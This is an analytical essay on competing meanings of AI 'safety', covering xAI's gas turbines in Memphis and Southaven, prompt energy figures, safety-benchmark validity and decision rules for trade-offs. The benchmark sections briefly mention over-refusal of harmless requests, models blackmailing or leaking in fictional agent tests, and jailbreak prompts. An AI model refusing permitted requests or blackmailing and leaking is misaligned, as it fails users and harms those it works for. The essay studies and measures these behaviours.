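The diagram suits the Gemini message, a single event that can go in the middle, better than it suits the allegations in the Setzer lawsuit. Dependence on a chatbot can build up over months of pleasant conversations, and the user's family, friends and health also affect it. These features supposedly put systemic harm beyond the engineers' methods.

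Some systemic harms, meanwhile, are easy to measure. If recruitment software rejects qualified Black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones, an auditor can count the rejections. Researchers can also test for harm to a group in the case of the fully booked clinic. The argument from method is convincing for slow damage to democracy, but it supports distinguishing harms that engineers can assess from harms they cannot, and both psychological and systemic harms include some of each.

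Leaving systemic harm out of the definition of safety may also hide it. If no safety assessment covers a harm, the developer has less reason to collect data on it, and the lack of data then makes the harm look rare. Thomasen describes a similar effect in the drone rules, where leaving privacy out of "safety" gives the least protection to the people most likely to be spied on. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* adds that sociotechnical methods have a long history in safety engineering, so they are harder to dismiss as foreign to the field.

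Fearnley and colleagues want systemic harm to be addressed, but under "ethical AI", a wider category that includes safe AI. They think that keeping the two categories apart would help people see when safety and ethics conflict. The separation works only if someone has the duty and the power to deal with harms classed as ethical. A company can often overrule its own ethics committee, whereas a regulator can keep an unsafe medical device off the market.

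## Safety of the environment: evidence from physical measurement

Damage to air, water and land is easier to classify as a safety issue than damage to democracy, because some safety standards already cover environmental damage. Habli notes that system safety traditionally dealt with injury and then with property, and added the environment only more recently. AI policy documents often discuss energy and water under "sustainability", separately from accidents and misuse, so a document about AI safety may omit a data centre's exhaust even though the exhaust can make people ill.

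### The environment in official definitions

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident broadly in *Name it to tame it*, as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. This includes harm to "property, communities or the environment". If the harm is only possible, the event is an AI hazard. Smoke from a power plant built to train a chatbot could count as an incident, because training is part of development and the harm can be indirect.

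The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is narrower, and includes serious harm to the environment only if an incident or malfunction of an AI system leads to it. Pollution from a power plant would not qualify if everything was working as planned. Habli defines AI safety by the harm that the *use* of AI causes, which could exclude harm from training, but he also wants engineers to trace causes through the whole supply chain.

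The OECD's AI Principles cover the natural environment under sustainable development and well-being, and safety under a separate principle with robustness and security. The OECD therefore treats pollution both as a possible AI incident and as a matter of sustainability.

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report, a series that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit in Britain, listed risks to the environment among its systemic risks. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and many other experts (2026), concentrates on "emerging risks", which CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* describes as risks linked to the most capable systems. That description fits helping someone make a weapon better than it fits electricity use, which also depends on how many people use a model and how efficiently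 it runs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) covers environmental implications and security in the same section.

### The energy behind a prompt

Companies often report the energy or water consumed by a single use of a model. A life-cycle assessment adds up the emissions from mining, chip-making, construction, operation and disposal. Studies of a particular site estimate what the site emits and what people nearby breathe.

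The best-known figure for a single use comes from Google. In August 2025 the company reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and caused emissions equivalent to 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide. For a billion such prompts a day, the electricity comes to

1,000,000,000 × 0.24 watt-hours = 240 megawatt-hours a day

240 megawatt-hours ÷ 24 hours = 10 megawatts

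The water comes to 260,000 litres a day, and the emissions to 30 tonnes.

This calculation treats every prompt as if it used the median amount of energy, but the total depends on the mean. Suppose that 99% of prompts use 0.24 watt-hours and 1% start long agent tasks that use 1,000 times as much. The median is still 0.24 watt-hours, but the mean is 2.64, and a billion prompts a day would draw 110 megawatts instead of 10. As people give agents more long tasks, the median becomes less useful for estimating the total.

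Google's energy figure includes the AI chips, idle machines and cooling, but leaves out training, hardware manufacture, the network outside the data centre and the user's device. The figure also goes out of date quickly. Google said the energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, and the models and how people use them have changed since.

The emissions also depend on the accounting method. On a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, using 240 megawatt-hours would emit 96 tonnes, not 30. Google's figure is lower because it takes into account the clean electricity the company buys. Those purchases may lead to more wind and solar farms, but a data centre can still use electricity from gas when the wind drops.

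Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that data centres of all kinds use about 4% to 5% of US electricity, and that the Electric Power Research Institute projects a share of 9% to 17% by 2030. These figures measure electricity use rather than harm, which depends on how the electricity is generated and who lives nearby.

### The energy that safeguards need

Safety measures also use electricity. Anthropic protects some of its models with classifiers, smaller models that read prompts and answers and block help with, for example, chemical weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported that the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. If electricity use rose in proportion, the 10 megawatts in the example would become about 12.4. Anthropic later reported a version that added about 1%, which would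 be about 0.1 megawatts in the example.

Both figures measure computing, not electricity, and come from one company's filters. They don't cover monitoring agents during long tasks or testing a model before release. But the difference between them suggests that a safeguard's energy use depends heavily on its design, so a high early figure is a poor reason to do without one.

### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

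Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX and also known as SpaceXAI, trains and runs its chatbot, Grok, at two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The local grid could not supply enough electricity for Colossus 2 as soon as the company wanted it, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. It had done much the same at Colossus 1.

| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
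|---|---|---|
| Location of the turbines | Memphis, Tennessee | Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line |
| Most temporary turbines reported | 35 | 69 |
| Permanent turbines with a permit | 15 | 41 |
| Result of the appeal against the permit | Rejected in December 2025 | Permit upheld in November 2026 |

In a critical letter to Musk in July, Frank Pallone (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote that at least 16 turbines stood at Colossus 1 by June 2024 and that the county health department considered them exempt from permits. In July 2025 the department approved 15 permanent turbines with equipment to reduce nitrogen oxides and said that xAI had met all the applicable rules, the Tri-State Defender reported. Opponents appealed, but the county's air pollution board voted 6–1 to uphold the permit.

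Mississippi also exempts mobile generators that run for less than a year. In July 2025 its environmental regulator told xAI that the Southaven turbines would need no permit, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). In January 2026, however, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that treats even portable turbines as stationary sources of pollution. Under the Clean Air Act, a major stationary source needs a permit before construction begins.

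### What the turbines did to the air

To link a turbine to an illness, researchers have to establish what leaves the exhaust stack, how it spreads, how much it adds to the air people breathe and what that does to their health. The evidence is most detailed on emissions. The first 27 turbines at Southaven could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which help to form smog, along with up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde. These figures come from Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by lawyers who are suing xAI. As the site grew, potential nitrogen oxide emissions rose to about 5,000 tons a year, according to Pallone. All these figures are estimates of potential emissions, and actual emissions depend on how long and how hard the turbines run.

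The 41 permanent turbines would emit nearly 20 tons of fine particles a year under their proposed permit. Per turbine, that is less than a tenth of the upper estimate for the temporary ones. The two figures may rest on different assumptions, but such a large gap suggests that the permit dispute is about pollution as well as paperwork.

Evidence about the air itself is mixed. In *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, Batbaatar and colleagues put xAI's reported emissions from Colossus 1 into a computer model that the EPA recommends. The model predicted that fine-particle levels would rise by about 1% in two Memphis neighbourhoods, where they were already above the national limit. Satellite data showed no significant change in fine particles after the data centre opened, and two days of ground measurements in June 2025 broadly matched the model.

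TIME commissioned another satellite analysis from researchers at the University of Tennessee, who found that average nitrogen dioxide had risen by 3% since June 2024 and that peak levels close to the data centre had risen by 79%. Both studies may be right. Batbaatar and colleagues used satellites to study fine particles, and the nearer of their two neighbourhoods is two and a half miles from the site. A few bad days also affect a peak more than an average, and a before-and-after comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the turbines from the effects of changes in weather or traffic.

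The city of Memphis also commissioned tests, conducted on 13 and 16 June 2025, and announced that they had found "no dangerous levels" of pollutants. MLK50, a local news site, reported that the city called the results "only a snapshot in time". Two days of tests can detect a large, constant increase in pollution, but they cannot show pollution levels in another season or during a turbine malfunction.

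Residents therefore hosted their own monitors from November 2025 to March 2026. In the Westwood and Whitehaven area, fine particles averaged more than 15 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with the EPA's annual standard of 9 (Stephenson, 2026, *Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed to unsafe*). The health department objected that the low-cost monitors don't meet EPA requirements. The researchers had checked them against approved monitors for a month, which partly answers the objection. But the measurements covered only four months, while the standard is for a full year, and the monitors could not distinguish xAI's particles from those of the refinery, factories and other power plants nearby.

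For Southaven, the main estimate of harm to health is a forecast about the permanent turbines. A study announced in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) predicted that the turbines would raise fine-particle levels by as much as 0.5 micrograms per cubic metre in some communities and cause $30 million to $44 million of damage to health each year. The law centre commissioned the study and represents opponents of the plant, which is a reason to have someone else check the study's assumptions, but not to dismiss it.

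The small increase that Batbaatar and colleagues found in Memphis doesn't show that the effect at Southaven is also small. By July, Southaven's turbines had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, compared with 105 megawatts for the first 16 turbines at Colossus 1. At full power, Southaven's turbines would generate enough electricity each day for nearly 180 billion of Google's median prompts.

### The residents and the company

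The neighbourhoods near Colossus 1 were polluted long before xAI arrived. In Boxtown, a few miles away, 90% of residents are Black and the median household income is $37,000, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *The AI data center boom will harm the health of communities*. Residents there were already far more likely than the average American to get cancer from industrial air pollution. A 1% increase is small, but it adds to a burden that people in richer districts don't have.

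In Southaven the turbines are half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. Taylor Logsdon, who lives nearby, told Gaffney that the noise keeps her children awake. Gaffney compares it to a plane that is always taking off. Logsdon and other residents have brought a class action over lost sleep and lower property values (Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026)). Noise is easier to trace than fine particles because residents can hear where it comes from and investigators can measure it at their homes.

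The company's main defence is that it relied on what the state regulator told it. It also put up a $7 million sound wall, which Gaffney found did little to muffle the noise. WREG reported that in Memphis the company promised equipment that would make the permanent plant "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country". The company also promised an $80 million plant to recycle wastewater and spare the aquifer that supplies Memphis's drinking water. That project is behind schedule, and Pallone wrote that construction might not resume until March 2027.

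### The legal position

The civil rights organisation NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI in April 2026. They want the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, require the best available pollution controls and impose penalties. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it threatened AI innovation and national security. Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the case but not end it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

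On 30 October the judge also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She accepted that the state had told the company it needed no permit, but held that this did not bind the court and that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources. The court has yet to decide whether xAI is liable.

In July the company agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027 (Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*), and it said full removal would take a year (Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). The permanent plant can go ahead, because Mississippi's permit board upheld its permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The company may also be fined over alleged breaches of its water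 permits (*SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026)).

Penalties on this scale may not deter a company in a hurry from building before it has settled its permits. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one that lasts a year. If the court found a year-long violation for each of the first 27 turbines, the total would be about $1.2 billion. Gaffney quotes an industry estimate that AI data centres bring in $10 million to $12 million of revenue a year per megawatt. At that rate, the 495 megawatts from those turbines could support $5 billion to $6 billion of revenue a year, though profit would be lower.

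### The November ballot measures

Opposition to data centres extends well beyond Memphis. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against them in nearly every local ballot measure on restricting their construction. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, published that month. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

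Opponents mentioned utility bills as well as water use and air pollution, so the results do not measure how many voters think data centres are unsafe. The results also come from places where opposition was already strong enough to put a measure on the ballot. But they show that many communities want a say before construction starts, which Southaven's residents did not get over the temporary turbines.

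### Does pollution belong under AI safety?

The argument for including pollution is that it harms people, even though the harm does not come from the model's output. If turbine smoke worsens a child's asthma, a chatbot's polite and accurate answers do not reduce that harm. The connection between the AI system and the pollution is also unusually close in Southaven, where xAI brought in the turbines to power its own data centre. Readers of a company's safety assessment will not learn about the smoke if the assessment covers only the model's output.

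Critics reply that every industry uses electricity and water, so using them is not a property of an AI system. The same turbines could power a steelworks, and the same model would pollute much less if it ran on hydroelectric power. Governments already have air-quality laws and specialists to apply them. They also regulate a car's exhaust separately from its crash safety, although both can kill people.

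It helps to break the harm down:

harm = energy used × pollution per unit of energy × harm per unit of pollution

The amount of energy used depends partly on the AI system, since a larger model or a longer chain of reasoning needs more computing. Pollution per unit of energy depends on the power supply, and harm per unit of pollution depends on how many people live nearby and how healthy they are. Testing the model alone therefore can't reveal the harm, as the critics say, but the same is true of a triage tool, whose safety depends on the hospital around it. A developer that chooses its own site and power supply has much control over all three factors.

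Pollution from making or running an AI system therefore belongs in an assessment of that system's safety if someone can trace the harm. Energy use alone does not show that a system is unsafe. Air-quality officials may still be the best people to measure the pollution.

AI may also reduce environmental harm elsewhere, for example by helping to run factories, buildings and power grids more efficiently. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut emissions in 2035 by about 5% of the energy sector's total, far more than data centres would emit. The estimate was a scenario rather than a forecast, and the agency warned that such wide adoption was not guaranteed. Some of the savings could disappear if cheaper energy services led people to use more of them.

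Such savings can offset carbon dioxide emissions because carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. Formaldehyde and noise affect people nearby, so a more efficient factory in another state does not reduce the exposure of a family half a mile from the turbines.

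## How the senses conflict, and how to decide between them

Two senses of safety conflict only if improving a system in one sense makes it worse in the other. A chatbot powered by noisy turbines does well in one sense and badly in another, but these senses don't conflict, because the company could quieten the turbines without making the chatbot any worse. The distinction matters because someone has to choose between the senses only when they conflict.

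The table rates six systems in all five senses. "Unknown" means that the evidence discussed so far does not settle the question.

| System | Normative | Substantive | Perceived | Social | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driverless cars | Mixed | Good on city streets, unknown for deaths | Poor | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI medical devices cleared in the US | Good | Unknown for many | Mixed | Unknown | Unknown |
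| AI-supported breast screening in Sweden | Unknown | Good at finding cancers, unknown for deaths | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Character.AI's chatbots | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown |
| Clearview AI in Canada | Poor | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown |
| Grok and its Southaven turbines | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Poor for noise, disputed for health |

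More than half the cells in the table are unknown, so nobody could say which of these systems is safest overall. The known cells show many differences between the senses of safety, but they don't establish that any two conflict. For example, Waymo's cars frighten people but seldom injure them, and reassuring people would not make the cars crash more often.

Comparing only a few systems can suggest a conflict that isn't there. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared tests of AI agents. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot dangerous behaviour in records of what agents did, and AgentHarm tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks itself. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64 on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). With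 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Better evidence of a conflict comes from changing one thing about a system and measuring what else changes, or at least from knowing how one change would cause the other. Five mechanisms could plausibly cause a conflict.

### Effort that goes into passing the test

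Suppose ten engineers work on a triage tool, and the regulator's test covers only adults with chest pain. The company moves three of the engineers from children's cases to preparing for the test. The tool is now more likely to pass, but mistakes in children's cases go unfixed. The move improves normative safety but reduces substantive safety.

AI developers face a similar temptation with benchmarks, because they can raise some scores without doing any safety work. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports that scores influence purchasing guidelines and the documents in which developers describe their models, but that researchers rarely check what the scores measure.

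Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how many safety benchmarks have this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models. They checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on safety benchmarks, where a higher score always meant a safer result.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Rank correlation with capability |
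|---|---|---|
| Recognising moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

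Scores on around half the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For comparison, math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at about 0.82.

TruthfulQA still has some value despite its high correlation with capability, since a model that repeats fewer myths misleads fewer people. But a better score is not evidence that the developer did anything beyond building a more capable model. The more capable models also did worse on sycophancy and weapons knowledge, so a company that published only its TruthfulQA results could present each new model as safer while other dangers grew.

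Later work has confirmed part of this result and complicated the rest. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Results on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was strongly negative, which means those scores still depended on capability but tended to fall as it rose.

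BBQ, a test of bias, shows how this can happen. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other tests of bias. Companies often report BBQ as the only bias result for a new model.

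Safety scores on newer tests of agents do not simply rise with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' tendencies towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. In the study by Wang and colleagues, more capable models did better at ordinary retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the study included 40 models, so it may not hold for models in general.

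Independence from capability does not make a test good, however. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged records that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of R-Judge's records are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 would be 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, though the program cannot tell a safe record from an unsafe one. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can look harmless.

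A perfect score may also come from something other than the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 because a filter blocked every attack prompt before it reached them. The filter protects anyone who uses the models through it, but these scores are not evidence of how the models would behave without it.

Most safety benchmarks also don't resemble ordinary use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the benchmarks it reviews rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges, and that only 38% explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

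All this shows that a developer could raise a safety score without reducing harm, but not how much effort developers have actually shifted toward raising scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a European Commission review that lists misaligned incentives and gaming among the problems with benchmarks, but listing these risks does not measure that shift. Road design is a closer precedent, since highway agencies discouraged designers from exceeding the minimum standard. Ren and colleagues recommend publishing every new safety benchmark together with its correlation with capability, which would be an inexpensive remedy.

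### People who feel protected take more risk

Risk compensation means people behave less carefully because something protects them. In its extreme form, risk homeostasis, people adjust their behaviour until they are back at the level of risk they are comfortable with, so safety measures would achieve nothing.

A simple formula shows how much compensation that would take. If a measure cuts the risk of an activity by a fraction b, and people respond by behaving in a way that raises the risk by a fraction c, then

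new risk = old risk × (1 − b) × (1 + c)

Suppose better brakes halve the risk of a crash, and drivers respond by taking 20% more risk. The new risk is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 of the old one, so the brakes still prevent 40% of crashes. Drivers would have to double the risk they take to cancel the benefit.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers cancelled the benefit of car safety regulation by taking more risks. In *Give PrEP a chance*, Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019) trace the idea of risk compensation to that work and note that later researchers found its results to be wrong.

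The best evidence since then mostly shows small effects or none. *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (2020) brings together systematic reviews of helmets for cycling and skiing, drugs and circumcision to prevent HIV, and vaccination against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. The reviews gave no good reason to think any of these made people more reckless, and vaccinated people were less likely to have unprotected sex. In six randomised trials, wearing a face mask did not reduce hand washing, and in two of them people with masks reported washing more.

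Some experiments do find that people take more risks when they wear protective equipment. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), participants wore an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in a laboratory task, even though the helmet offered no protection in that task. The experiment shows that protective equipment can affect behaviour, but not that helmets lead to more injuries on the road.

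Researchers rarely compare how much a safety measure changes people's behaviour with how much it protects them, but they have done so for masks. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) sent experimenters into the streets of Paris to ask more than 4,500 pedestrians for directions. Pedestrians stood between 1 and 4 centimetres closer if the experimenter wore a mask. The team then modelled infection under extreme assumptions, with masks only halving the risk and people moving 15 centimetres closer. Even then, the shorter distance never cancelled the mask's protection.

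The evidence on cars is less settled. Most studies of drivers are observational, and the literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* finds mixed results.

Compensation could be a bigger problem for AI systems that depend on human supervision. A helmet works whether or not the cyclist pays attention, but a triage tool may rely on nurses to catch its mistakes. Suppose it makes ten dangerous mistakes per 1,000 patients and nurses catch six, so four reach patients. A new version makes seven mistakes, but the nurses trust it more and catch two. Five mistakes now reach patients, so patients are less safe even though the software is more accurate.

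These numbers are invented. The studies of masks and helmets cannot show how often this happens, only that it would be wrong to assume that it does. A hospital that has the better version should install it and keep measuring how many mistakes the nurses catch.

### Fear that leads to the wrong rule

A city might ban Waymo's robotaxis after a frightening video. Residents would feel safer, but more of them would be hurt if they travelled with average human drivers instead.

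Nobody seems to have counted how often rules about AI turn out like this. There is a similar case in public health, though the fear there came from experts. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization warned that wearing medical masks unnecessarily could create "a false sense of security" and lead people to neglect hand washing. Researchers who reviewed the evidence in the BMJ concluded that the idea of such "risk compensation" was a greater threat than the behaviour itself, because it could delay useful measures. They did not measure how much delay it had caused.

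Fear can also draw attention to a real hazard, as happened with the video of a Waymo car passing a school bus. A regulator can respond to public fear without basing the content of a rule on it. It could pass a temporary measure, state which harm the measure should reduce, and let the measure expire unless that harm falls. Toronto's temporary ban on sidewalk robots had some of these features.

### Protection that moves harm to other people

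For example, a hospital triage tool might move a man with mild chest pain from fifth place in the queue to second, in case he is having a heart attack. Three other patients then each drop one place. If one of them has a burst appendix, the tool has protected one patient by endangering another. Nobody can move up a queue without someone else moving down, so the hospital can only avoid this conflict by hiring more doctors or making the tool more accurate.

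Chatbots face a similar problem when they refuse requests. A chatbot that won't discuss dangerous doses of a medicine may stop a poisoner, but it also turns away a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests in tests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. This finding compares different models, so it doesn't prove the conflict is unavoidable. A model that better understood the parent's situation could do well on both kinds of request.

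Governments sometimes deliberately shift harm from some people to others. Thomasen cites the writer Medina Bazargali on FindFace, a Russian facial recognition company that claims to make Moscow "safe". The authorities use its system to identify, detain and deport migrants from Central Asia. Bazargali adds that they can later use the same cameras to identify peaceful protesters, so residents who welcomed the system may become its targets.

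### Safeguards that use resources

Money, staff time and electricity used for one safeguard are not available for another. Thomasen points out that police surveillance can require a large budget that a city might have spent on safety in other ways. A hospital faces the same choice if it can afford an outside audit of its triage tool or another nurse, but not both.

The conflict with environmental safety is often small. Anthropic's redesigned filter, for instance, needs very little extra computing. Testing can also use little electricity. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing on H200 chips for their whole study. At roughly 0.7 kilowatts a chip, that is about 735 kilowatt-hours, or as much electricity as three million of Google's median prompts. The figure leaves out cooling, and probably also the commercial models that ran on their developers' own machines. Even so, electricity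 use would be a weak reason not to test for a company that answers a billion prompts a day.

### A choice between three systems

Suppose a hospital has to choose between three triage tools, and a panel has scored each tool from 0 (worst) to 10 (best) on every sense of "safe".

| | Normative | Substantive | Perceived | Social | Environmental | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 32 |
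| B | 4 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 31 |

If the hospital adds up the scores, it buys A. If it requires at least 5 for every sense of safety, only C qualifies. If it puts substantive safety first, it buys B. The panel's findings are the same in each case, so the choice depends on the decision rule.

Adding scores assumes that a point is worth the same in every column, so it isn't a neutral method. The substantive score might come from patients' deaths and the perceived score from a questionnaire. Adding them treats one point of reassurance as worth one point of survival, and nothing in the measurements supports that. If substantive points count double, B scores highest with 39, followed by A with 38 and C with 37.

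Multiplying the scores avoids part of this problem, because doubling every score in a column doubles all three products and leaves the order unchanged. C then wins with 9,072, against 8,640 for A and 5,292 for B. But multiplication needs a meaningful zero, and it is hard to say what zero social safety would be.

The total may also count some evidence twice, because compliance and public confidence matter largely as evidence about harm, which the other three columns are meant to measure. A leads in the total because it complies best and worries people least. Without the normative and perceived scores, the order reverses, with B at 23, C at 18 and A at 15.

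A minimum score prevents a hospital from offsetting serious damage in one sense of safety with excellence in another, but it is crude. Tool A misses the minimum by one point, which could be a survey error. If the panel lowered the minimum to 4, A would qualify along with C and have a higher total. If the panel raised it to 7, no tool would qualify, and the hospital would have to keep its present system.

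Putting substantive safety first fits the purpose of a triage tool best, but B's other scores need explaining. A system usually either meets a law or doesn't, as with lane width, so a normative score of 4 doesn't show what the hospital most needs to know, which is whether B breaks a binding law. If it does, the hospital cannot buy it, but if B only falls short of a voluntary standard, it may well be the best choice. The 3 for perceived safety suggests that patients might stay away, which would undo some of B's advantage. The hospital could run a trial to find out whether they do before it decides.

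### Which harm, to whom, by what test

Some of the confusion would disappear if people who call a system "safe" also said which harm they mean, who might suffer it and how the system was tested for it. Wang and colleagues propose something similar for benchmarks, where developers would report a safety score together with what it measures, how they calculated it and which models they compared.

The hospital's director would then replace "the tool is safe" with a statement a parent could act on: "The tool ranked 30 of 30,000 adult patients dangerously low, and we have not tested it on children."

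Such statements can still mislead, because a company can report only the harm on which it does best. They also don't settle whether 30 mistakes are acceptable. Some decisions, such as whether a device may go on sale, must be yes or no. A regulator can make that decision and publish the detailed statement with it.

### Safety cases that record the trade-offs

A safety case can include the reasoning that a short statement leaves out. Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry more than 60 years ago and spread to others, especially transport and energy. Most existing cases deal with physical harm, but Fearnley and Habli describe recent attempts to cover ethical problems and existential risks too. They want developers to explain why some risks were given more weight than others, how the trade-offs were made and who made them.

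A good safety case for tool A would have to justify the 4 for social safety. The justification might be that residents of one district distrust the tool, but the hospital has offered them a nurse's assessment instead, and a patients' council accepted this for a year. Someone could challenge each part of this, for example by asking how many people use the alternative or whether anyone from the district sits on the council.

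The method has limits because the developer usually writes the case and has an incentive to make it persuasive. Naming the harms helps, because an outside reviewer can more easily notice that a list omits children or noise than find a flaw in 200 pages of test results. It also means the developer has to decide what to leave out. A developer that writes "we did not consider effects on the community" at least tells the buyer to look elsewhere for that information.

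### A narrow rule within a wider idea of safety

Thomasen offers a way to do this for laws and policies by placing each one on two scales. The first runs from narrow aims, such as preventing a collision, to comprehensive ones, such as people's wellbeing and trust in one another. The second runs from individual interests to collective ones.

| | Individual | Collective |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Canada's privacy guidance for drone pilots | Toronto's temporary ban on sidewalk robots |
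| Narrow | Canada's binding drone rules | Police use of facial recognition to identify suspects |

Thomasen prefers policies in the top row but accepts narrow rules that state their aim. She suggests that an aviation agency that recognised its aim was narrow might consult people on the ground and ask for more evidence of dangerous flights before closing the airspace over a protest.

She also lists questions for lawmakers, including whose safety a rule protects, whom it leaves out or harms, and whether anyone has asked those people what they need. Asking these questions can identify people whom a score would miss. Lawmakers could learn, for example, that the panel that scored the three triage tools never spoke to patients who avoid the hospital.

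The framework has no method for choosing between conflicting answers, and its comprehensive aims are hard to test. Labeling a narrow rule honestly helps only if another body deals with what the rule leaves out. Thomasen suggests that broader safety might even allow bolder innovation, because people who can cope with harm can take more risks. That is plausible, but she does not test it.

### Who should set the thresholds

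In the choice between triage tools, lowering the minimum from 5 to 4 changed which tool won, so whoever sets the minimum can decide the result. No technical authority can supply the right minimum because, as Fearnley and Habli point out, deciding which risks are acceptable involves value judgements.

Developers know their systems best, and for a new kind of model they may be the only people who can propose a safety threshold quickly. But they also profit from a low one. Independent engineers have less to gain and can estimate how many patients a given threshold would harm, but they aren't trained to decide how much harm is acceptable.

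The people who bear the risk have the best claim to be heard, but giving them the final decision has drawbacks. Residents could refuse every nearby site for a data centre, and the centre and its turbines would move to a town with less influence. Patients who fear a triage tool could block one that would save other patients' lives.

It makes most sense for a legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, to set the threshold for serious harms after hearing from engineers and the people at risk. Voters can remove a government that sets it badly, which they can't do with a company's safety team or a private standards committee. A hospital or a city could set its own threshold for smaller risks, as long as it publishes its reasons.

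The panel should also publish the minimum score before anyone tests the tools. Otherwise, a panel that wants to buy A can look at the results and find a reason why 4 is good enough. New evidence may later justify changing the minimum, but the panel should then apply the new one to all three tools and explain the change.
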